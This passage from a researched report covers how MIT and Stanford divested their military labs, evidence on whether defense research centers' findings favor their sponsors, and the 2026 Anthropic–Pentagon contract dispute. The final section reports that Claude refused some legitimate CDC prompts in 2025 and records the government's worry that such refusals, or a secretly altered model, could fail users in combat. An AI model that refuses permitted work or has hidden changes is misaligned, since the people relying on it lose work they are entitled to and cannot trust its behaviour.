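It was unclear who would pay for the new work. Johnson told the faculty that the contract for the Polaris and Poseidon missiles would not be renewed, but he was not sure there was enough money to convert the laboratories, according to The Harvard Crimson (1969). Without it, MIT might have to cut its ties with them completely. Draper, who left as director that month, did not object to a laboratory for urban problems. "But why tear down what we've already built up?" he asked in The Harvard Crimson's *M. I. T. Lab Head Draper Retires Following Shift in Research Policy* (1969).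 He expected some researchers to leave for better-paid jobs if civilian funding fell short.

The antiwar groups didn't trust the plan either. One of them, the November Action Coalition, obtained a private memo from the laboratory's new director, Charles Miller, and said it proved that the conversion was "nothing but a fraud." *M. I. T. Labs to Continue War Research, Says NAC* (Sternhell, 1969) reported that Miller denied this. In early November, 375 members of the coalition blocked an entrance to the laboratory for three hours. Several hundred police officers, some with shotguns and dogs, broke up the blockade.

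MIT used its new powers to begin reviewing every research proposal from the two laboratories, through a committee under the chemist John Sheehan that was nicknamed the "Morals Committee." The Instrumentation Laboratory wanted to design the guidance system for Trident I, the Navy's next submarine missile, and considered the job essential to its future. Its proposal was delayed because of doubts that the work met the new policy.

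In May 1970 Johnson ended the experiment and announced that MIT would give up the laboratory. One academic year was too short to find new customers. More than half of the laboratory's work in 1969 was for NASA, and the Apollo program was winding down, so MIT was asking the laboratory to stop its missile work just as it was losing its largest source of civilian work. The failure is therefore weak evidence of whether a slower, funded conversion could have succeeded.

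### Draper leaves and Lincoln stays

MIT kept Lincoln Laboratory. Albert Hill, MIT's vice president for research, explained that Lincoln's work was "not so close to the hardware," according to The Harvard Crimson's *M.I.T. Gives Up Control of I-Labs*. Lincoln built experimental satellites and studied how to tell an incoming warhead from a decoy, but it did not design missiles for the Navy to deploy. A committee reviewing contracts could use this distinction, but it would have meant much less to a student who objected to nuclear weapons, since Lincoln's research was also preparation for nuclear war.

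The Instrumentation Laboratory was renamed for Draper in January 1970 and became a separate division of MIT that June, with its own board under Hill. MIT's *Report of the President* (1972) lists the board's three aims for the separation: a result acceptable to the laboratory's staff and sponsors, no serious financial loss for MIT, and a reasonably quick process. The aims did not include reducing the amount of weapons work.

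The board considered employee ownership and a sale to a large defense contractor, but chose to make the laboratory an independent nonprofit. The laboratory's value lay in its people and their ideas, and its sponsors wanted objective advice about the equipment they bought from manufacturers. The Air Force had preferred nonprofits such as Aerospace for the same reason.

The new organization was close to its military customers from the start. Its first president was Robert Duffy, an Air Force general who had managed missile guidance programs. John Foster, the Pentagon's director of research, helped bring about the separation and later joined the board. The Draper Laboratory became fully independent on July 1, 1973.

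By then the laboratory already had the missile contract that MIT had hesitated over. The Navy had given it overall responsibility for Trident I's guidance in 1971, two years before the legal separation. MIT still owned the laboratory, but evidently no longer applied its policy to a division that was about to separate. Trident I entered service in 1979. The laboratory went on to design the guidance system for Trident II and the basic guidance technology for the Air Force's MX missile.

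MIT's accounts show how its research spending changed in the first years after the decision. The Draper figure for 1969–70 is calculated from the 8 percent decline MIT reported the following year.

| | 1969–70 | 1970–71 | 1971–72 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draper Laboratory | About $50 million | $46 million | $43 million to $46 million |
| Lincoln Laboratory | $64 million | $59 million | $70 million |
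| MIT campus | $58 million | $62 million | $69 million |

Draper's early decline was at least partly due to NASA's funding cuts. The laboratory later recovered. It had 1,714 people, including students, in June 1971 and slightly more than 2,000 full-time employees in 1988. It could also charge a fee on its contracts and spend some of the money on research it chose. The larger contraction came when the Cold War ended and Trident II development finished, and by 1995 the laboratory had 1,104 employees.

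In 1983 Cambridge voters could have imposed the restraint on Draper that MIT had given up. A referendum proposed making the city a nuclear-free zone, which would have threatened the laboratory's missile work there. The laboratory helped organize a campaign against the measure, with money from all over the country, and 60 percent of voters rejected it. Paul Gray, the president of MIT, also publicly opposed the measure.

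### Stanford sells its research institute

Stanford's students wanted to do more than separate the university from SRI. In 1969 a committee of faculty and students considered three options. The majority wanted to sell the institute to itself, with legal covenants forbidding chemical weapons research, counterinsurgency and other "morally offensive" work. Some members thought such covenants were too vague to enforce, and preferred to sell SRI for the best price and put the money to good use. A radical minority wanted Stanford to keep SRI, take firm control and redirect its research.

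The protesters agreed with the minority. Their guidelines, reproduced in Altenberg's *A3M (April Third Movement), Stanford University*, called for turning Stanford and SRI into a center of research for peaceful purposes. They also wanted the trustees to end all classified research at both places.

On April 9, 1969, students occupied the Applied Electronics Laboratory on campus, where Stanford did much of its own classified work. They set up a child care center in one laboratory and a bookstore in another, and used the building's print shop to publish what they learned about the research there. They stayed for nine days, until Stanford's president threatened to suspend them. About 8,000 people then gathered outdoors to debate the issue, and voted overwhelmingly to commend the movement for drawing attention to it.

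The students won on campus when the academic senate adopted guidelines on April 24 that in effect banned classified research at the university. About $2 million in contracts at the Stanford Electronics Laboratories no longer qualified.

In May, Stanford's trustees voted to separate SRI from the university without restrictions, though they hoped it would do more for society. The trustees argued that restrictions would cripple a first-class research organization, and that absorbing SRI would commit Stanford to contract research on a scale foreign to a university. A poll of SRI's staff had found little support for any limits on contracts and considerable support for leaving Stanford. Students blocked the entrance to an SRI building in protest, and the police drove them off with clubs and tear gas.

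Under the plan the trustees presented in January 1970, SRI would pay Stanford 1 percent of its gross revenue until the payments reached $25 million. At SRI's 1969 revenue of $58 million, that would have taken about 43 years. SRI separated from Stanford later in 1970.

Stanford's campus ban on secret research sent some of the work straight to SRI, the institute the university was giving up. One campus laboratory closed, and 25 of its staff moved to SRI with $800,000 in contracts. This was probably the clearest sign that separation could move secret research off campus but not end it, since the same people continued the work a few miles away.

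### Other universities

The Office of Technology Assessment describes similar trouble at other universities, which faced opposition on their own campuses. Johns Hopkins, by contrast, had lost its Army office in 1961 after a quarrel with the sponsor.

| University | Center | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Princeton, Columbia and Michigan | Institute for Defense Analyses | Students protested their universities' ties to the institute, at Princeton from fall 1967. The institute continued to work for the Pentagon. |
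| George Washington | Human Resources Research Office, which studied training and psychology for the Army | The Army ended its sponsorship of the office as a federal center by September 1972. |
| American | Special Operations Research Office, which studied guerrilla warfare | Professors and students turned against it in the late 1960s. The Army ended its sponsorship by September 1972. |
| Wisconsin | Army Mathematics Center | A bomb killed a researcher in August 1970. The center lost its status as a federal center but kept the Army's support. |
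| Rochester | Center for Naval Analyses | The center drew campus demonstrations. In 1983 the Navy chose the Hudson Institute to run it. |

In June 1968 universities ran 10 of the Pentagon's 16 federal research centers. By fiscal 1995 they ran 2 of 10, both laboratories, and no longer ran any of the Pentagon's study centers. Protest was only one cause of the decline, since the Army was cutting its research centers anyway.

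### Who gained from the separations

There is little evidence that the separations reduced military research. Congress caused some of the change on campuses. The Mansfield Amendment, part of the military authorization law for fiscal 1970, limited the Pentagon to research with a direct and apparent military purpose, and the Pentagon dropped $8.8 million in university projects as a result. Congress loosened the wording a year later. At MIT, the Pentagon's support for campus research fell only slightly.

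Lincoln, which stayed with MIT, did more of the nondefense work the Pounds panel had wanted. In 1970–71 its air traffic control group grew from 10 people to 28, with about half the group's funding coming from outside defense, and the laboratory expanded a project on medical care. But MIT acknowledged that this work was a small part of what the laboratory did. In fiscal 1994 the Pentagon still supplied $275 million of Lincoln's $328 million in funding.

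The universities gained some independence. MIT no longer had to answer for the design of nuclear missiles, or Stanford for SRI's counterinsurgency studies. MIT gave up the overhead money but kept many of the benefits. Over the next 25 years, 725 of its graduate students earned degrees while working at Draper, which by 1997 was also funding more than $2 million a year in campus research. MIT still depended on the Pentagon to fund Lincoln Laboratory.

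The laboratories lost an owner that could have restrained them. Morgan and colleagues count this among the benefits, because the former MIT laboratory could make decisions more easily without MIT's hierarchy and was free to pursue its missile work. This loss of restraint is the main argument against separating a laboratory from its owner to limit objectionable research. The owner's reputation improves, but the people who object to the work lose their influence over it, and the laboratory depends more on the customers who want it.

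This loss can be overstated. For most of the Cold War, MIT and Stanford had hardly restrained their laboratories, and they began to try only under intense pressure, which faded after 1970. A stricter owner might also have driven away the engineers, and the Navy could have hired them somewhere else, as SRI hired Stanford's.

Draper's engineers had designed the guidance for every generation of the Navy's submarine missiles. The Pentagon worked hard to keep the laboratory intact through its separation from MIT, presumably because a replacement would have been slow and expensive to build. As the owner, MIT could at least have made the Navy choose between a delay and a different designer. It did hold up the Trident proposal for a few months, but it lost the power to do so when it gave up the laboratory.

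## Evidence on whether the centers' findings favor their sponsors

A center can be independent of manufacturers, universities and shareholders and still produce findings that favor its sponsor. In four audits between 1995 and 2022, GAO examined the centers' trustees, conflict-of-interest policies and customer ratings, but it did not test whether their conclusions favored their sponsors. The most detailed evidence comes from individual cases, especially RAND's research on the Vietnam War, in which two teams started from the same interviews and drew opposite conclusions.

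### How a study can favor its sponsor

A study can favor its sponsor through the choice of question, even if every statement in it is true. If an office asks which of two bombers to buy, the study it receives will not address whether it needs a bomber. According to GAO's *Federal Research* (2019), the Pentagon's five study centers began about 600 projects a year between fiscal 2013 and fiscal 2017, and about 93 percent of them started with a request from the department.

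Organizations also tend to study what they would like to do. When the Pentagon looked at ways to limit the damage from a nuclear attack in 1964, the Army studied missile and bomber defenses, the Navy wrote one study on attacking enemy missile submarines and another on basing American nuclear weapons at sea, and the Office of Civil Defense studied civil defense. Each study may have been accurate, since each organization knew its own programs best, but an official who read only one would have had a lopsided view of the choices.

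An analyst's assumptions can determine what a study recommends. Suppose a new transport plane costs $90 million and saves $4 million a year in fuel and repairs. It pays for itself after 22.5 years, so an analyst who assumes 30 years of service will recommend it and one who assumes 20 will not. Both assumptions are reasonable, and few readers will check them.

A few rounds of comments may also soften a finding from "the plane cannot reach its targets" to "range remains a challenge." An unwelcome report may stay in draft until the decision has been made, and outsiders will not know that anything is missing.

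How often a center agrees with its sponsor does not show whether it is biased. Sponsors employ capable people who are often right, so an honest adviser should often agree with them. Suppose a military service asks a center to evaluate 100 programs, and the center endorses 85. If 85 were sound, the center may have judged every program correctly, but if only 70 were, it endorsed at least 15 that it should have rejected. An outsider would need an independent judgment of the programs to tell which had happened.

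Studies that challenged a sponsor's plans don't settle whether a center's findings favor sponsors overall, either. A center could produce one like RAND's bomber-basing study every few years and soften the rest.

The centers' official reviews have a similar problem. GAO found that the Air Force's 2015 review of Project AIR FORCE highlighted 28 of the 207 projects completed over five years, and an Air Force official said that RAND had picked the examples. The examples were meant to show how the Air Force had used RAND's work to become more efficient, so they are weak evidence about the other 179 projects.

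### Two readings of the Viet Cong

In late 1963 Henry Rowen, then at the Pentagon, set aside money for a study of the Viet Cong, the communist-led insurgents in South Vietnam. RAND gave the job to Joseph Zasloff, a University of Pittsburgh academic who knew the country well. Martini and colleagues recount that Zasloff's first paper, written in Washington, repeated the usual view that North Vietnam directed the insurgency. He then went to Vietnam, where he and John Donnell spent most of 1964 on a project to interview captured insurgents, and he returned with a very different view of the insurgency.

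The two men concluded that the core of the movement were disciplined fighters in their thirties who had lived through the war against France and believed they were fighting for social justice and land reform. Ordinary villagers were angry about the violence in the countryside, especially the bombing. The Viet Cong seemed to gain support as American and South Vietnamese forces used more firepower.

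The team briefed General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, who asked whether the Viet Cong believed in God. His senior staff insisted the findings had to be wrong. A young officer who worked with the team was convinced headquarters would have stopped the study if it had known what the team would find. In Washington the team briefed John McNaughton, the assistant secretary of defense who had sponsored the research. Rowen remembered telling McNaughton afterward that they had signed up with the side that was going to lose, and McNaughton agreed.

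The report, Donnell, Pauker and Zasloff's *Viet Cong Motivation and Morale in 1964* (1965), came out in March 1965, the month the first American ground troops landed. McNaughton did not suppress it. He seems to have believed it and supported the war anyway, because he had already decided that the United States had to show its allies it would fight hard even if it lost.

Some of RAND's managers decided the research needed to be more "actionable." Guy Pauker, who had co-written the bleak report, proposed asking what the Viet Cong feared instead of what kept them fighting. Leon Gouré, a RAND specialist on the Soviet Union, took over the project. The Air Force already liked his alarming reports about Soviet preparations for surviving a nuclear war.

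Gouré made a quick trip to Vietnam in the fall of 1964, skimmed the interviews and concluded that the Viet Cong feared American air power above all. After a few more months of research, he said that the evidence contained no case of someone joining the insurgency directly because bombing or shelling had hurt civilians. He thought most peasants were neutral and would cooperate with whoever controlled their area. He even thought it useful that people were fleeing their villages, because this shrank the Viet Cong's economic base.

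The word "directly" made his claim much easier to defend. A farmer who lost his house to a bomb and joined the Viet Cong a year later, saying he wanted land reform, presumably would not have counted. The interviews were also a poor sample for this question because they were with prisoners and defectors, which left out everyone who had joined after a bombing and was still fighting.

RAND's budget for research on Vietnam rose very quickly from $100,000 to $1 million, and much of the new money came from the Air Force. Gouré regularly briefed Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, as well as Congress and reporters. Walt Rostow, an adviser to President Lyndon Johnson, used Gouré's findings in optimistic speeches he wrote for Johnson.

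The formal sponsorship complicates the claim that the Air Force paid for the conclusion it wanted. Donnell and colleagues had written their bleak report for McNaughton's office, International Security Affairs, and Gouré wrote his hopeful ones for the same office and the Advanced Research Projects Agency. Gouré had also reached his main conclusion before the budget grew. The budget increase is better evidence that a sponsor rewarded a welcome finding than that it ordered one. Still, the reward gave RAND a reason to hesitate before correcting him.

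RAND researchers who had conducted or reviewed the interviews were the first to object that Gouré was misreading them. RAND recruited Konrad Kellen, who later signed the 1969 letter calling for withdrawal, to reexamine the evidence.

Kellen's *A Profile of the PAVN Soldier in South Vietnam* (1966) described 40 soldiers from the North Vietnamese army (PAVN), 32 of them prisoners and 8 defectors. RAND's interviewers had used a questionnaire that Gouré himself devised. Kellen treated a trait as typical if more than half the men shared it. His typical soldier was intelligent, skeptical and sure that the Americans had invaded South Vietnam. Hardship sometimes shook this soldier's hope of an early victory, but usually not his belief in the cause.

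Kellen used interviews based on Gouré's questions and still found a determined enemy, so the questionnaire alone cannot explain Gouré's optimism. Kellen's work was also useful to the sponsors, because he thought such soldiers might be very vulnerable to well-designed propaganda and suggested what it should say. That September he asked Gouré in a memo whether anyone could guarantee that bombed villagers would not join the Viet Cong.

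RAND then sent Gus Shubert to inspect the Saigon office. He found its staff demoralized, Gouré's methods shabby and his conclusions untrustworthy. By then even Westmoreland found Gouré's optimism a bit extreme. RAND pulled Gouré out of Vietnam in April 1967. He later returned for another project and was much less optimistic.

RAND deserves some credit because its staff challenged their colleague Gouré, whose findings were bringing in money, and its managers eventually removed him. But his first reports had come out in August 1965, so the correction took about 20 months, and he was briefing senior officials while the United States was expanding the war. Decades later, Shubert still shook with anger at his own failure to control Gouré, and said the project was one of the few at RAND that "really affected people's lives."

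The case also shows how a slant can arise without anyone giving a dishonest order. Gouré may have believed everything he told McNamara. Managers wanted their research to matter, so they replaced a question that had produced bad news with one likely to produce better news, and chose Gouré, who liked the new question, to study it. The Air Force then paid for more of this research.

### Reports that the public saw and reports that it did not

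In 1966 another RAND analyst, David Mozingo, wrote a paper that anticipated North Vietnam's ability to launch an offensive in the South. Colleagues reviewed the draft repeatedly, and Mozingo came to believe that RAND did not want to release it. RAND released the paper after the Tet offensive of early 1968, when, in his view, it made RAND look farsighted.

Stephen Hosmer's study of what would happen after a communist victory was much easier to publish. Hosmer predicted that the winners would execute very large numbers of people, which supported the Nixon administration's case against a quick withdrawal. RAND published the study as a confidential report in April 1970, even though a colleague thought its reasoning was deeply flawed. A month later the Pentagon declassified it and gave it to the press, and in June a commercial publisher agreed to print it as a book.

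These two reports are too few to prove a pattern, and some of the criticism of Mozingo's paper may have improved it. But they show how a sponsor could distort the public record by declassifying only the reports it likes, without altering any of them.

RAND produced a good deal of work that its sponsors disliked. Gerald Hickey, an expert on Vietnam's highland peoples, offended powerful officials in 1962 with a report criticizing the program to move villagers into fortified settlements, but he stayed on RAND's payroll in Vietnam longer than any other researcher. In later studies of individual provinces, RAND researchers concluded that the American pacification campaign had emptied much of the countryside instead of securing it, and they challenged the official surveys that showed progress.

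The historian Edwin Moise, one of the reviewers in Martini and colleagues, thinks the pressure fell mainly on publication. RAND usually let analysts work on unwelcome research, but the analysts might have trouble getting it released, even as a classified report. Moise also notes that RAND's analysts usually started out in favor of the war, and that those who turned against it tended to know a lot about Vietnam. The six who called for withdrawal in 1969 had done much more work on the country than the four colleagues who answered them. This suggests that the research did not simply follow the sponsors' wishes, since the specialists should then have been the war's firmest supporters.

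Outsiders got an unusual chance to check this work in June 1972, when RAND's interviews, about 2,400 of them filling 62,000 pages, became public. Historians have since used them to write their own accounts of the war. The 1975 foreword to Kellen's report acknowledged "substantive disagreement" among the researchers and said that their views had totally different implications for American operations. The description was honest, but it came ten years after Gouré's first reports. An official who had heard only Gouré in 1965 would not have known how strongly his colleagues disagreed with him.

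### Bombers and submarines

Another way to look for slant is to compare advisers who worked for different military services. In the late 1950s the Air Force and the Navy disagreed about what it took to deter a Soviet nuclear attack. The Air Force had bombers and was building land-based missiles, while the Navy was developing Polaris, a ballistic missile launched from submerged submarines.

In January 1957 the Naval Warfare Analysis Group gave Admiral Arleigh Burke, the chief of naval operations, a study which concluded that nuclear submarines were the best launchers for the new missile, because they were hard to destroy and the country would need relatively few of them. Burke argued that a small force made up mainly of Polaris submarines was enough for deterrence. The National Security Archive's *How Much is Enough?* (2009) describes how Navy leaders developed this idea, which they called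 "finite" or "minimum" deterrence.

RAND, which still got most of its money from the Air Force, wanted a broader range of options. Its 1959 study, *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, rejected a simple choice between attacking cities and attacking the enemy's forces. It argued that the country needed to deter a general war and also to fight one if deterrence failed, and so needed very different plans for different circumstances.

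Each conclusion suited the service that paid for the research. If the only goal is to threaten Soviet cities after a surprise attack, a few hidden submarines may be enough, and much of the bomber force looks unnecessary. If the country must also be able to destroy enemy bases and keep control of its forces through a long exchange, it needs more weapons, including some that the Air Force would operate. The disagreement was therefore mostly about the goal, which calculations could not settle.

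The comparison is suggestive but not conclusive. The Navy's analysts worked in the office of the chief of naval operations, so the comparison was partly between an in-house staff and an outside center. The Navy's study was also about introducing a particular missile, while RAND's was about the whole military posture. Analysts may have gone to work for the service they already agreed with. One side may also have been right, in which case only the other was slanted.

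RAND's earlier work makes the case that its findings favored its sponsor a little stronger. Its bomber-basing study judged a deterrent by whether it could survive a first strike, and a submarine at sea was very attractive by that standard. But RAND mostly recommended better ways to protect bombers. In 1954 this may have been because the Navy's Polaris missile did not exist yet. By October 1958 RAND was examining Polaris for the Air Force in Oliver's *Polaris Weapon System* (1958), a working paper that RAND reserved the right to change or withdraw.

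### What the audits measured

GAO's *Defense Research and Development* (1995) listed the affiliations of everyone who had been a trustee of a Pentagon center in fiscal 1993. Of these trustees, 21 (15 percent) were retired admirals or generals, and 16 sat on more than one center's board. Eight trustees and officers left the centers that year for executive jobs in the federal government.

Thirteen trustees also sat on the Defense Science Board, making up 21 percent of its members. Two years later, a task force of that board recommended keeping the centers. GAO does not say in its summary whether any of the 13 served on the task force, but the overlap is a reason not to treat the board as a complete outsider.

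GAO's *Federally Funded R&D Centers* (1996) found that the 141 trustees also had ties to 447 companies. Fifty-one of these ties were to companies among the Pentagon's 100 largest contractors. One trustee sat on the boards of two centers and was affiliated with a major U.S. weapons producer.

These numbers show who could have influenced the centers, but not whether anyone did. A retired general might press a center to support the Air Force, or might know enough to spot a weak argument for a new bomber. Determining which happened would require evidence of what trustees did when a sensitive study came before them, which GAO did not examine.

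The 1996 GAO audit examined the safeguards themselves. Its abstract calls the Pentagon's controls on objectivity "sparse and inadequate," but the report itself is milder. GAO explained that the Pentagon had issued little specific guidance because it considered the risk of abuse low. The Pentagon had left the details to each sponsor, so the safeguards varied by center. In its agreement, MITRE promised only to avoid putting its staff in situations with a conflict of interest. The Center for Naval Analyses had to collect yearly statements from every employee and could fire people who failed to report a conflict.

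The 1996 audit also cited a finding by the Pentagon's inspector general that all the trustees had disclosed their affiliations, as their centers' policies required, but that the contracting officers for nine of the ten centers did not personally know about them.

By 2019 the rules were much more detailed, and GAO found that all five study centers had policies that matched them. RAND screened its staff before each project, and the Institute for Defense Analyses had software that looked for ties to companies in the field under study. GAO read the policies and interviewed officials and the centers' representatives, but it did not check whether the conclusions of finished studies followed from the evidence.

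The problems the centers described to GAO all involved individual employees. One RAND employee inherited stock in the middle of a project and sold it. Another stepped aside from a project because it related to a spouse's commercial work. The Center for Naval Analyses moved an employee to a different project because the employee's spouse worked for the Navy.

This last precaution is sensible but odd, because the center treated one family's connection to the Navy as a possible source of bias while itself depending on the Navy. The government has no comparable procedure for the center's own dependence. Pentagon officials even told GAO that a sponsor's control over a center's business affairs could limit the risk of organizational conflicts of interest. That may be true of conflicts with industry, but the same control makes the center more dependent on its sponsor.

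A compliant policy is therefore weak evidence of independence. Nothing in the accounts of Gouré's work suggests that he owned shares in an aircraft company or had a relative who sold bombs, so he would probably have passed every check the centers now use. Likewise, the loose controls of the 1990s do not prove that the centers' studies were slanted, and GAO did not identify a slanted study in any of the four audits.

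GAO's 2019 audit describes some findings that a sponsor might not have liked. In 2013, RAND's National Defense Research Institute studied why weapons programs ran over budget and concluded that the Pentagon needed to reexamine the assumptions behind its estimates. Officials said the study helped persuade them to change their policies and training. But an office that wants to control costs may welcome such criticism more than the managers of a particular weapon would. GAO also chose its 22 projects as illustrations, so they cannot represent the thousands of others.

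Sponsors do rate their centers every year, and these ratings come closer to measuring the work itself. According to GAO's *Federal Research Centers* (2022), the sponsors of nine of the ten Pentagon centers used surveys or similar methods to ask offices what they thought of the studies they had requested. The questions covered the quality of the work, the center's responsiveness and the working relationship. One sponsor said that a score of three or lower out of five led to a discussion of whether the center needed to take corrective action.

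Such surveys can reveal late or careless work, but they are a poor way to detect slant because the people who fill them out are the ones a slanted study would please. The center has another reason to avoid low scores if they lead to corrective action.

The sponsors of six centers told GAO that they struggled to measure effectiveness because a study's results may take years to appear or be hard to quantify. The Navy improved on this by hiring an outside company to evaluate its center, but the company relied on customer surveys and interviews with Navy officials. The Pentagon's central research office had no guaranteed access to the centers' yearly ratings, and the Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendation to provide them. Even with the ratings, the office would still be comparing customer satisfaction.

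### How to test for slant

A better test would start with a list of every study a center begins, including those it later drops. Researchers would pick those evaluating a program on which the sponsor had already taken a position, for example in a budget request. Readers who did not know who had paid for each study would then classify its conclusion as favorable, unfavorable or mixed. The researchers could compare the results with those from studies of the same program for a different customer, such as Congress or another service.

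A fair comparison of studies ordered by Congress and studies ordered by sponsors has to cover the same programs, because Congress tends to order studies of programs that are already in trouble. Those studies would be more negative even if every center were honest.

There may also be too few studies for other customers. If the centers begin 600 projects a year and 93 percent are for the Pentagon, about 210 projects over five years are for other customers. If one in five of those evaluated a suitable program, researchers would have about 42 studies, too few to reliably detect a modest slant, such as a center endorsing 80 percent of its sponsor's programs when it should have endorsed 70 percent.

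Cost forecasts would make a clearer test, because they can later be checked against actual costs. If a center's forecasts were 30 percent too low for its sponsor's weapons but only 10 percent too low for another service's similar weapons, the extra 20 percentage points would suggest a slant toward the sponsor, since ordinary optimism should affect both groups. Anyone running this test would have to allow for changes that nobody could have predicted, such as Congress cutting an order in half.

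They could also compare the first full draft of a report with the version the center released, to see whether conclusions usually became more favorable to the sponsor after its officials commented. Some of those changes would correct real mistakes, so an expert with no tie to the center or the sponsor would have to judge whether each one was justified. This method would detect softening during review, but it would miss cases where an analyst had softened the first draft in anticipation of the officials' comments.

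Some of the records needed to check whether RAND's findings favor the Air Force already exist. Since 2015, Project AIR FORCE has kept a database of each completed project's approach, conclusions, outcomes and recommendations to the Air Force. A RAND representative told GAO that the database was useful for showing the value RAND provides. A researcher looking for bias would also need the same information on projects that RAND never finished, and clearance to read the classified ones.

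## How AI labs depend on national security customers in 2026

The leading AI labs get very little of their money from the Pentagon, unlike Aerospace, which gets nearly all of its money there. On revenue alone, the labs should find it much easier to tell the Defense Department something it does not want to hear. But in February 2026, when Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, refused a contract term that the Pentagon wanted, the government went far beyond ending the contract.

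### What the labs sell

The most detailed account of one lab's military business comes from a lawsuit. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts that neither Anthropic nor the government disputed. American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Defense contractors also build Claude into products they sell to the government.

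In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, though the Pentagon may spend much less. The office made agreements with the same limit with other AI companies that year. In August, Anthropic and the GSA announced a deal to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government.

Anthropic gave military users looser terms than ordinary customers. They could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which software instead of a person would control deadly force. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two exclusions and could not see what the Pentagon did with the model.

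The Pentagon also runs its own platform, GenAI.mil, which offers several labs' models to its three million personnel. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research, told a House subcommittee that more than 1.4 million people had used it in five months and had entered 65 million prompts, or about nine per user each month (*Statement by the Honorable Emil Michael*, 2026). He said nine writers in an Army corps had used it to write the orders for an exercise in six weeks, a job that usually takes a team six to nine months. He also said the Pentagon had just made agreements with eight American companies to put AI on its Secret and Top Secret networks, but he gave no prices.

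### A day's revenue

Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Multiplying each figure by four gives annual rates of $68 billion and $5.6 billion. The table compares these rates with the most the Pentagon could have spent under the 2025 agreement.

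| Pentagon spending | Share of revenue at the 2025 rate | Share of revenue at the 2026 rate |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million a year for two years | 1.8% | 0.15% |
| $200 million in one year | 3.6% | 0.3% |

The whole agreement is worth slightly more than one day's revenue at the 2026 rate. By comparison, the Air Force supplied 22 percent of RAND's revenue in 1994.

These percentages exclude what Anthropic earns from companies that work for the military. Anthropic told the court that if the government's measures took full effect, it could lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients, and "multiple billions of dollars" of its 2026 revenue. Even $2 billion would be ten times the ceiling of the Pentagon agreement. Anthropic had reason to give the court a high estimate, but it still suggests that direct sales were a small part of the business at risk.

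### The demand for "any lawful use"

In fall 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing how to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

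Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the two exclusions in emails to Michael. He objected to autonomous warfare mostly on technical grounds, arguing that Claude could not yet do it reliably and that a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible, and that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it was unhappy.

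At a meeting with Amodei on February 24, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable," but said that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defense, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. The threats were inconsistent, since they implied that Claude was both a danger to the military and essential to it. Amodei refused publicly on February 26.

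When Amodei told the Pentagon that his own product was not good enough for a job, he was giving the kind of frank advice it pays its research centers for. But officials can ignore RAND's studies, while Anthropic wanted a binding limit on what officials could decide.

### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how the military fights, within the law, and that a supplier should not have a veto. It also denied wanting to do what Anthropic feared. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement.

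If that was true, the exclusions would have burdened the Pentagon little, and Anthropic could fairly ask why the Pentagon would not put them in a contract. One answer is that someone has to decide when the exclusions apply. Suppose a hundred drones attack a base faster than its crew can respond, and the commander wants software to choose which to shoot down first. People could disagree about whether this counts as lethal autonomous warfare, and the commander would have no time to settle the question. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception.

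Michael was also troubled when, during a military operation, an Anthropic executive asked one of the Pentagon's software vendors about the use of Claude. He took the question as a sign that the company might object during combat. The court record does not include the reason for the executive's concern. Before the deadline dispute ended, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use of Claude.

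A supplier's limits could also cause a failure without anyone at the company intervening, because AI companies train their models to refuse some requests and nobody can reliably predict everything a model will refuse. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem, but a similar refusal during a battle could get people killed. Government lawyers added that Anthropic might secretly change a future model to reflect its own "moral and policy judgments."

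Anthropic replied that it cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. A new version has to replace the old one entirely, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version before using it. The government eventually backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a back door, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Its remaining concern was that it did not trust Anthropic.

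If the Pentagon distrusts Anthropic, it has a good reason to buy from another company, and Anthropic accepted that it could. Anthropic's lawyer said at a court hearing in May that the government could simply not buy Claude if it didn't meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The Pentagon replies that even if it did not buy Claude directly, contractors could still use it in software they build for military systems.

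### The designation and the two courts

On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic." As he worded it, the ban would have kept military contractors from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

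Officials normally use the "supply-chain risk" designation for companies they suspect of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). Hegseth formalized Anthropic's designation on March 3. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both cases on March 9.

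| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
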